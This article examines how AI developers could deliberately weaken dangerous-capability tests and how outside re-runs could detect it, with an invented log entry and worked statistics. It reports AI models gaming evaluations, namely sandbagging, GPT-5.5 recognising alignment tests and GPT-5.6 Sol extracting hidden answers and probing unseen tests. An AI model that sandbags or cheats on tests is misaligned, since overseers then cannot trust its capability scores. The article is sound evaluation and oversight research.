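# Outside re-runs of AI developers' capability tests as a check on deliberately weak testing

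## What is a weak capability test, and why might a developer record one?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do at its best rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. Several developers have published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to levels of capability, so a model that scores below a given level can go on sale without that level's safeguards.

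A developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by running the test badly. If the model gets poor tools, one attempt at each task and little computing time, it will do worse than it could, and the developer can still log the result as a full evaluation. The log would be authentic but would understate what the model can do. Outsiders could check for this by running the test again on the same model files, with the resources that the developer stated, and comparing the scores. How much such a check can reveal depends on what goes into a test and what causes low scores.

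### From a feared harm to a score

Nobody can directly measure whether a model would help an amateur attack a power grid, so evaluators test it on related tasks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a risk model that names an attacker, a kind of harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. From this they derive proxy tasks that a computer can score. They use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to recover a random string hidden in a target system. Evaluators count the flags the model recovers and compare the total with a threshold set beforehand, which in this example marks what a "cybersecurity apprentice" could do. If the model falls short, they infer that it cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentice's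 level, and so cannot lead to harm by this route.

After writing the tasks and before counting the flags, evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To attack a practice network, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. Evaluators can also improve the prompts, allow repeated attempts, use more computation, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks. A trajectory is one complete run on one task, from first prompt to final answer.

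A capability threshold is the level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate. If a model's scores on the automated tests stay below preset levels, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it reported that the group had reviewed the results and placed neither model at High in any of the three areas. That judgement may well have been right, but it depended on how hard the testers had tried to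 get a high score.

### Why a low score proves little by itself

Solving a capture-the-flag challenge shows that a model is capable of it, unless the answer had leaked or the task had a loophole. But a model may fail either because it can't solve the challenge or because it didn't get the help it needed. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability, while a safety claim needs an upper bound.

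Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that upper-bounds what a model might achieve on a task in deployment. OpenAI's framework claims less, calling any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of elicitation is to establish an upper bound. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolds currently available, and to reassess as methods improve.

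How hard evaluators should try depends on the kind of attacker they represent. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, they want evaluators to improve the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning over several rounds, until the returns diminish. Redwood Research says a red team (people who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists it has to represent, and is probably more skilled.

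Under-elicitation is testing that draws out materially less than the model could do under the conditions that matter, whatever the cause. The elicitation gap is the difference between the recorded score and the score the same model reaches on the same tasks with stronger elicitation. Some gap nearly always appears later because people keep inventing better scaffolds. The problem is the part the developer could have closed at the time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that, for capability claims, "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure".

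### What a developer can turn down

A test's elicitation budget is its stated resources: tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, time, tools, fine-tuning and staff effort. A developer controls all of these, along with the scaffold, the model version and the scoring rule.

Scaffolds differ in how they handle long tasks, where the record of earlier steps outgrows what the model can take in at once. Some condense that record as they go, a technique called compaction, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks with compaction than without. A scaffold that retries failed actions may also let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler scaffold. Some tasks are much harder without tools such as a debugger or a web browser. A run that reaches its token or time limit before the model finishes is scored as a failure.

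The effect of attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model solves a given task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten independent attempts and more than 99% in fifty. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that lacks a necessary fact will lack it every time. Still, an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked can keep trying, and at *p* = 0.1 needs ten tries on average (1/*p*). If each try costs $4, a success costs about $40. OpenAI recommends that reports consider this expected cost per success alongside the success rate, since a low rate can matter a good deal when retries are cheap.

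A test can also be weak because of which model is tested. Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal is scored as a failure even if the model could do the task. Testing without fine-tuning misses abilities that a determined user with the model files could train into the model. A scoring rule can understate ability by averaging over attempts when an attacker needs only one success, or by counting a broken task as a failed one. Evaluators might also pick tasks the model does badly on, which Goemans and colleagues list as one way their own argument could fail.

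### A log entry that reads as a full evaluation

The following entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Release candidate 4; file fingerprint attached |
| Risk area | Cyber: exploitation of software vulnerabilities |
| Tasks | 40 capture-the-flag exercises, reviewed by experts |
| Scaffold and tools | Standard agent loop; command line |
| Budget | 1 attempt per task; 200,000 tokens per attempt |
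| Scoring | Automatic: flag captured or not |
| Result | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Threshold | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Conclusion | Full evaluation complete. Below threshold; no further safeguards needed |

The fingerprint is a short string computed from the model file, and it changes if anyone changes the file. An outsider would therefore notice if the developer later handed over a different model.

Every line above the conclusion could be true and the test could still be weak. The release candidate has its refusals switched on, and five of the 34 failures were refusals. The standard loop has no compaction, so the longer tasks ran into the token limit. If the model would solve each of 20 failed tasks one time in ten, ten attempts at each would add about 13 flags (20 × 0.65), for a total of 19, three over the threshold.

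The entry reports "1 attempt per task", so a reader can't work out what ten attempts would have produced. It also omits the refusals and the truncated runs. The developer could argue that it calibrated the threshold of 16 for single attempts, so a pass@10 score is the wrong comparison. Whether that defence holds depends on the risk model, particularly on whether the imagined attacker can retry. Under OpenAI's playbook, the developer should report most of the missing detail and describe a score that still rises with budget as performance under that budget. The entry's result line is acceptable by that standard, but its conclusion line is not.

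### Four explanations for six flags

The model may really be unable to do the tasks. In that case, no effort a plausible attacker could make would raise the score much, and the log is accurate.

A test may be weak because of honest under-elicitation, where the evaluators try to draw out the model's full capability but miss something. This is easy to do. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) call the science of elicitation nascent and note that the best techniques change quickly. Redwood Research describes some unintended failures. A model may keep an aversion to harmful tasks after training meant to remove it, or it may imitate how a human would do a task when a quite inhuman strategy would work better.

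In deliberate under-elicitation, the settings may be identical, but the developer chose them because they keep the score down. Goemans and colleagues call both cases "prosaic underelicitation", meaning that the evaluators were not rigorous enough. That is fair for a safety argument, since the model is equally dangerous either way, but the difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust the developer's next log entry. Balesni and colleagues mention a more serious variant, which they leave out of scope, in which a developer trains a model to do badly on the evaluations. This also belongs with the deliberate cases because the decision is still the developer's.

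The remaining possibility is sandbagging, which here means that the model itself strategically underperforms. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a model that deliberately does badly to escape the restrictions a high score would trigger. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By 2026 evaluators were testing for it. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave GPT-5.5 a context in which high scores might lead to unlearning or block its deployment. According to OpenAI's account, the model still answered correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. This makes its correct answers harder to interpret.

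More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A conscientious team may do its best with a budget that a manager kept small to protect a launch date. Stronger elicitation, if it works, can distinguish a model's true inability from the other explanations, but telling whether the developer was honest requires evidence of what people at the company knew.

### Reasons to want a low score, and reasons not to

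Near a threshold, a few points on a test have large consequences for the developer. OpenAI can release a model that falls just below its High threshold, but if the model is just above it, the company must first build safeguards and satisfy its advisory group that they suffice. If the model is just above the Critical threshold, OpenAI must stop work. Goemans and colleagues name commercial pressure to deploy as a reason evaluators might choose convenient tasks, and Balesni and colleagues allow that developers may have an incentive for their models to look less capable.

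Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer pauses to put protections in place and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Version 3.0 of the policy therefore dropped the promise to reduce Anthropic's own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. (Anthropic revised the policy again in April 2026, with version 3.2.) When crossing a threshold commits a developer to less, the developer probably has less reason to hide the crossing, but the threshold also gives the public less protection.

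A developer might also run a weak test to save time and money. Balesni and colleagues note that strong elicitation takes both, so a company could end up testing weakly without anyone deciding to mislead.

Developers also have reasons not to record a weak test, and one is legal exposure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 companies followed Anthropic in adopting such frameworks, and that the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A misleading conclusion that once broke only a voluntary promise may now carry legal risk. The developer's reputation is also at risk, because many users will probe the model's capabilities for free after release, and some may publish results that contradict the log. The developer may also be advertising the model's skill at finding software bugs when its safety test failed to detect that skill.

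A developer also has its own reason to want accurate results, because it runs these models on its own systems. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to get around monitoring and sandboxing could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A weak test would leave the developer's own security staff misinformed.

These restraints work best against large gaps and much less well against a modest gap near the threshold, where setting the test budget slightly too low is enough to change the outcome and outsiders may never notice.

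### What a tamper-evident log proves

In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next one, and if an outside party holds a recent fingerprint, the developer cannot rebuild the whole chain undetected. *SCITT Architecture* (2023), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes a log in which issuers can add statements but cannot delete or alter earlier ones, which helps others hold them accountable. Such a log proves that an entry has not changed since it was written, but not that the entry was true or that the test behind it was good. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added this kind of log, called a hash chain, to a coding agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. It omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence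 in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly separate integrity from completeness, because no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. A developer could therefore run five tests and log only the weakest. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the general point that an unaltered record may still fail to establish the fact that matters.

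Dai and colleagues propose guarding against false records by keeping a second record outside the harness. Comparing the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs. This would not help with the invented example above, because the second record would match the log on all 40 tasks, the single attempts and the six flags. Zhao and colleagues ask for a rerun with everything held fixed to support claims of the form "our evaluation shows", but that rerun would probably produce about six flags again. Only someone who can run the model with different settings could find the other 13.

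## How much capability can a weak test leave out?

The count of 13 missing flags in the invented log entry is based on the assumption that the model would solve each of 20 failed tasks on one attempt in ten. Real gaps can be smaller or larger. In controlled comparisons from 2026, changing the settings moved the same model's score on the same tasks by between a fraction of a point and 28 percentage points. The size depended on what the testers changed and whether that change was useful for the tasks.

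### Fewer tokens

The broadest evidence on budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covered up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. The main experiment tested six models on five of these benchmarks, with three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold, a ReAct loop, in which the model takes an action, reads the result and acts again.

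Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the low end of usual practice. Compaction kept the long runs going. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if the model kept submitting the same one. Each model did five runs per task in each of two conditions. The feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right in one condition, and only confirmed that the answer had been saved in the other.

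The table gives average gains across models, in percentage points. The token column compares the top of the usual budget range with the study's cap. The last column compares a model's first submission with the best it reached by the end.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 |
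| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks. Each task is worth about eight points, and the authors report a gain of 11.7 plus or minus 11.0. Newer models may also have been trained on some of those problems.

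The 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is what a tester gets by starting from 16 million tokens, the top of the range in published tests on that benchmark. The range starts at about 473,000 tokens, and a developer testing at that end could miss far more of a model's capability. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from AISI's research that success rates on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. A developer that stopped at one million would have missed that rise while staying within normal practice. HealthBench scores, by contrast, were flat from 16,000 tokens upwards. The authors leave open two possible explanations, that the models had no more medical knowledge to give or that the smaller model grading the answers couldn't recognise better ones.

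The cyber results are the closest match for dangerous capabilities. AISI had already run ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per trajectory, and McFadyen and colleagues reused those runs. All ten models were still improving at the cap, but the threshold for "still improving" was low. A model's score only had to rise by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the second half of the budget. With 71 tasks and five trajectories each, two extra successes out of 355 would be enough. The Decoder's account gives a better idea of how much a smaller budget would miss. It reports that the models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took 50 million.

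A small token budget can completely hide a model's ability to finish a long task. The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that tested the same models with 20 million tokens would have truthfully reported no completions. AISI points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so a capped test disproportionately misses a model's ability to do long tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand the cyber skills of recent models.

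A small token budget barely lowers a model's score when the tasks are well within its ability. In May 2026, AISI reported success rates near 100% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, with only 2.5 million tokens. The budget matters most for a model that can do the tasks but needs many tokens to finish them.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, later models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between gain and release date. A token budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. A developer could keep the budget fixed, say it wanted comparable results across models, and thereby weaken the test with each new model.

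### Fewer attempts

Extra submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, they added about 14 points, while tokens beyond the usual budget added 0.3. Models made 90% of that 14-point gain within three or four submissions, so they could probably get most of it within a usual token budget. A developer could therefore report a generous token budget, allow only one submission, and get scores around 14 points lower on tasks like these.

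Such a log would still look more complete than most. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the benchmarks they used, including developers' model cards and independent leaderboards. They found no token limit in 69% of the sources, no number of submissions in 46%, and no number of trajectories per task in 56%.

Feedback on correctness is one of two features that push the study's scores up. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. The larger figure applies more to hacking, where an attacker often gets such feedback, than to planning a biological weapon, where there is no answer key to consult.

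The other is the credit for a model's best submission. A run counted as solved if any answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the authors rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. A real user would have to pick out the good answer, although a small pilot suggested that a second model could do much of this on some benchmarks.

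In other respects the study probably understates how much capability a determined tester could elicit, because it used only one scaffold and deliberately simple methods. The authors describe its results as a conservative lower bound.

Submissions within one trajectory build on each other. Separate trajectories start afresh, so the pass@k formula applies to them. It follows from the chance that a model fails *k* independent attempts in a row, which is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Over a set of *N* tasks, where the model solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, the score is the average chance of at least one success:

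pass@k = (1/*N*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

For a single attempt, this is the average of the *p*ᵢ, which doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Two models could both score 5% on one attempt even if one has a 5% chance on each task and the other has a 50% chance on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per task | 5% chance on every task | 50% chance on a tenth of tasks |
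|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 10.0% |

On a set of 40 tasks, each model would solve about two if given one attempt per task. With ten attempts per task, the first model would solve about 16, the threshold in the invented log entry, and the second would solve four. Even a careful reader could not tell the two models apart from a log of single attempts.

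The same reasoning limits how far a single-attempt score can fall below pass@k. If a model's expected score on one attempt is *s*, its pass@k is between *s* and 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. It equals *s* if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, because retries then change nothing. It reaches the upper limit if every task is equally hard for the model. Each further increase in a task's *p* adds less to the chance of at least one success, so pass@k is highest when the same total is spread evenly across tasks. For the entry's score of 15%, ten attempts could give anything from 15% to 80%.

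Repeating the tasks narrows the range. A task that the first model had solved once would fall again one time in 20, and one that the second model had solved would fall again one time in two. If testers have made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, they can estimate pass@k without assuming anything about *p*. They take the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that include a success:

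1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With one success in five runs, pass@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The formula cannot give pass@10 from five runs, so the number of logged attempts limits how far anyone can extrapolate.

Real benchmarks seem to be closer to the second model. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a task's full token budget on one long trajectory with splitting it evenly among ten short ones. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. If every FrontierMath problem had been equally hard and the short runs as good as long ones, ten tries would have solved nearly all of them. The short runs were probably worse, so ten full-length attempts might have added more than three points.

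Splitting the token budget across several attempts could even lower the newest models' scores. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. An entry that reads "10 attempts per task" may therefore describe a weaker test than one that reads "1 attempt", if both use the same total number of tokens.

### A worse scaffold

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models and registered the hypotheses in advance. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted 139 questions three times in each scaffold. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress, and the third made the model write a plan before it could use any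 tools.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap is the largest in the study, but it excludes runs that a software fault ruined. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points on the same questions.

Differences in tools may explain some of the Opus gap. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Because those two shared a set of tools, comparing them is a fairer test of the scaffold's structure. The differences between them were smaller but still large enough to matter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86.0% on the harder questions when it planned first and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. Planning first was the worst choice for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored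 only 22.6% on the easier questions with it. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the gaps could differ in normal use.

A smaller experiment found differences of similar size. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models on customer-service tasks in four scaffolds, with everything else fixed. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in its best scaffold and 40.0% in its worst. The gap is four tasks out of 15, each attempted once, so chance could explain much of it.

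Other studies found almost no difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three coding scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on seven models. On a set of hard tasks, the scaffolds' average scores across all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points, and every difference was compatible with zero. On another set, with four models, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex did better than METR's default scaffolds, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a plain ReAct loop.

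These results are evidence against the idea that a simple scaffold is a weak one, but they are weaker evidence against the worry that developers test weakly on purpose. An average over models is useful to someone choosing a scaffold for general use, but a developer has one model to test and can choose the scaffold that suits it worst. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* the best scaffold varied by model, with each of the three coming first on two models and a tie on the seventh. The results for single models were also less precise, and only eight of the 12 differences between pairs of scaffolds could be shown to be within 5 points.

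In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found the same pattern in 60,112 evaluations of tendencies such as bias and flattery, rather than dangerous capabilities. On average across six models, two of the three scaffolds changed scores by less than 2 points. The third, which breaks a question into pieces and hands them out separately, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's score on the same items by 18.8.

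Comparisons compiled from different sources are harder to interpret, because more than the scaffold may have changed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o on coding tasks and a narrower 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The narrower range may only reflect that scores near the top of a benchmark have less room to spread. It might also mean that better models depend less on their scaffolds, but Starace expected that too and found the opposite for Opus on the harder GAIA questions.

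Adding more tasks does little to make up for a poor choice of scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to measure how closely two scaffolds agreed in their rankings of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across the benchmarks, where 1 is full agreement. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have improved the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. These figures concern rankings, so they apply only loosely to whether a single model crosses a threshold.

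Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising the total number solved. Two scaffolds with equal scores may each reveal abilities that the other misses. Testers who ran both and counted a task as solved if either run succeeded could find more capability than they would with either scaffold alone.

### A stricter scoring rule

A developer can also lower a score after the runs finish by changing what counts as a success. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports 12 models' results under 26 combinations of answer format and scoring method. Four different models came first, depending on the combination. Gringras found that models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with multiple-choice questions than with open-ended versions of the same questions. Part of that gap comes from the marking, because a program read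 the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones.

The scoring rule had a far larger effect when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR expresses its results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

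METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs. Its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

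METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

METR's standard rule is reasonable, because a model that reads off the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could leave the instructions vague, count the resulting shortcuts as failures under the rule, and truthfully record a low score.

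Whether cheating should count also depends on the danger being tested. Getting hold of a hidden answer is little evidence that a model could carry out AI research by itself. But in a test of hacking ability, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is close to the skill the evaluators want to measure, so counting it as a failure would lower the model's score for showing that skill.

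## What can each kind of re-run reveal?

If an outsider exactly repeated the test in the invented log entry, the model would probably capture about six flags again. This would confirm the log but not reveal that the test was weak, because the re-run would have the same weaknesses.

An outsider has to change the test to find the fault in it. An exact re-run keeps the same model, scaffold, tasks, settings and budget. An equal-budget re-run keeps the model, the tasks and the stated budget, but the outsider chooses how to use it. A stronger re-run keeps only the model and the tasks, and uses a larger budget or better methods than those recorded in the log.

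### From six flags to 19

Exact re-runs catch some deceptions. If a model captured six flags in the developer's test but captures 15 in an exact repeat, the developer may have logged a false score or used a smaller budget than it claimed. The difference could also have an innocent cause, such as an unlucky original run or a bug that the outsider's setup doesn't share. If the model captures six flags again, a large lie about the score or the budget becomes unlikely.

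An equal-budget re-run can also show that the developer wasted its budget. For the invented entry, the outsider could switch on compaction, so that long tasks no longer hit the token limit, and reword the prompts to get fewer refusals. If these changes raised the score from six flags to ten, the developer could have captured four more flags with the same number of tokens. Most of the 13 flags that need repeated attempts would still be missing, because the stated budget allows only one attempt.

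A setting that costs nothing can matter a good deal. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three coding models on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a software engineering benchmark. They varied the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token. In one scaffold, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and only 20.4% at zero. A developer could choose zero and say, quite plausibly, that it wanted reproducible results. An exact re-run would repeat the low score, while an outsider free to choose the temperature could gain 11 points. (For another model, Devstral-2, the choice made no clear difference.)

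Before an equal-budget re-run, somebody has to decide which settings count as part of the budget and which the outsider may choose. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting one long run's tokens among ten short ones raised the average score on TerminalBench from 65.7% to 72.0%. On HealthBench, with each answer marked as a pass or a fail, it rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. The token budget was the same, but ten runs also gave the model ten chances to succeed. If the developer logged one attempt, an outsider who made ten would exceed the budget. But if a developer listed every setting as part of its budget, the outsider would have nothing to choose, and the equal-budget re-run would become an exact one.

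In the invented example, a stronger re-run with ten attempts per task would find about 19 flags. This would refute the conclusion that the model is below the threshold, at least if the imagined attacker can retry. It wouldn't show that the developer had lied, since every line above the conclusion would still be true. It might not show carelessness either, if the outsider used a method invented after the developer's test. If the stronger re-run also found only six flags, this would be the best available evidence that the model can't do the other tasks, though only with the methods the outsider tried.

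| Re-run | If the score matches | If the score is higher | Deceptions it catches | Deceptions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The log is probably accurate for its own settings | The logged score or budget is false, or one side had bad luck or a bug | False score; overstated budget | Budget badly spent; budget set too low |
| Equal-budget | The outsider found no better use for the budget | The developer spent its budget badly, or the log is false | Budget badly spent; also a false score or overstated budget, but without telling them apart | Budget set too low |
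| Stronger | The model probably can't do more with the methods tried | The log understates what the model can do | Budget set too low; also the other three, but without telling them apart | None of the four outright, but it can't identify the cause |

A stronger re-run can pick up any fault in the original test, but it does little to show which one. An outsider who can do all three re-runs should therefore start with the exact one, then do the equal-budget one, then the stronger one. If the exact re-run scores higher than the logged result, the log is suspect. If the exact re-run matches the log and the equal-budget one scores higher, the developer used its resources badly. If only the stronger re-run scores higher, the budget was too small.

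All three kinds of re-run use the developer's tasks, so none can reveal that the developer picked tasks on which the model does badly. To detect that, someone would have to examine the tasks or write new ones.

### What the industry calls replication

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). In confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's own work, while in robustness assessment they test the same safety claims by independent methods. Confirmatory assessment includes replication, or re-running the developer's tests to see whether the results are reproducible and accurate, as well as reviews of the methodology and of the reasoning from results to conclusions. Robustness assessment includes open-ended testing with the outsiders' own methods and deliberate attacks on the model's safeguards.

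An exact re-run is replication. Equal-budget and stronger re-runs are closer to robustness assessment, but they keep the developer's tasks so that the scores remain comparable. The Forum's open-ended assessors may bring their own tasks and can find dangers the developer never tested for, but their scores then can't be compared with the logged ones.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often reveals subtle problems. Outsiders who follow the written procedure may uncover mistakes in the original testing, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in the prompt. The Forum also describes limits to replication. Full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and it needs a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which are often hard to get. Perfect reproduction may be impossible if it would expose sensitive information, trade secrets or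 infrastructure that the company can't share securely. The models' randomness also makes results vary.

A perfect replication of a weak test reproduces its weakness. This is the most important limit here, but the Forum doesn't list it. The Forum's scheme could still catch the weakness through methodology reviewers, who read the test design without running anything and can identify methods that systematically underestimate risk. A competent reviewer would surely question one attempt per task and the lack of compaction, but couldn't tell whether the model missed one flag or 13 because of these choices.

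The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, and that models near or above one might also benefit from robustness assessment. This makes sense if the developer's tests are sound, but those same tests are used to estimate how far the model is from the threshold. A weak test makes a model look further away than it is, so a developer could get a lighter check by testing badly.

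### Two solved tasks and ten claimed attempts

An exact re-run can expose a false log, but only if the gap between the reported and repeated results is large enough to distinguish from chance. Suppose a developer claims ten attempts on each of 40 tasks and records two tasks as solved at least once, but actually made only one attempt at each. An outsider then repeats the test with all ten attempts.

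The log would fit either of the two models compared earlier. One has a 5% chance of solving each task and would solve about 16 of the 40 with ten attempts at each, while the other has a 50% chance on four tasks and would solve only those four.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two such counts when the numbers are small. In the first case, the log and the re-run together contain 80 results, of which 18 are successes. If the two records differed only by chance, any 18 of the 80 results would be equally likely to be the successes. The probability that exactly two of them would fall in the developer's half is

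C(40, 2) × C(40, 16) / C(80, 18)

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if only luck separated the two records. It equals the probability of one plus the probability of none, doubled to include equally uneven splits in the other direction. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

| | 5% chance on every task | 50% chance on four tasks |
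|---|---|---|
| Solved according to the log | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Solved in the re-run | 16 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| p-value, Fisher's exact test | 0.0003 | 0.68 |

The first gap is clear, but the second could easily be due to chance, even though the developer told the same lie in both cases.

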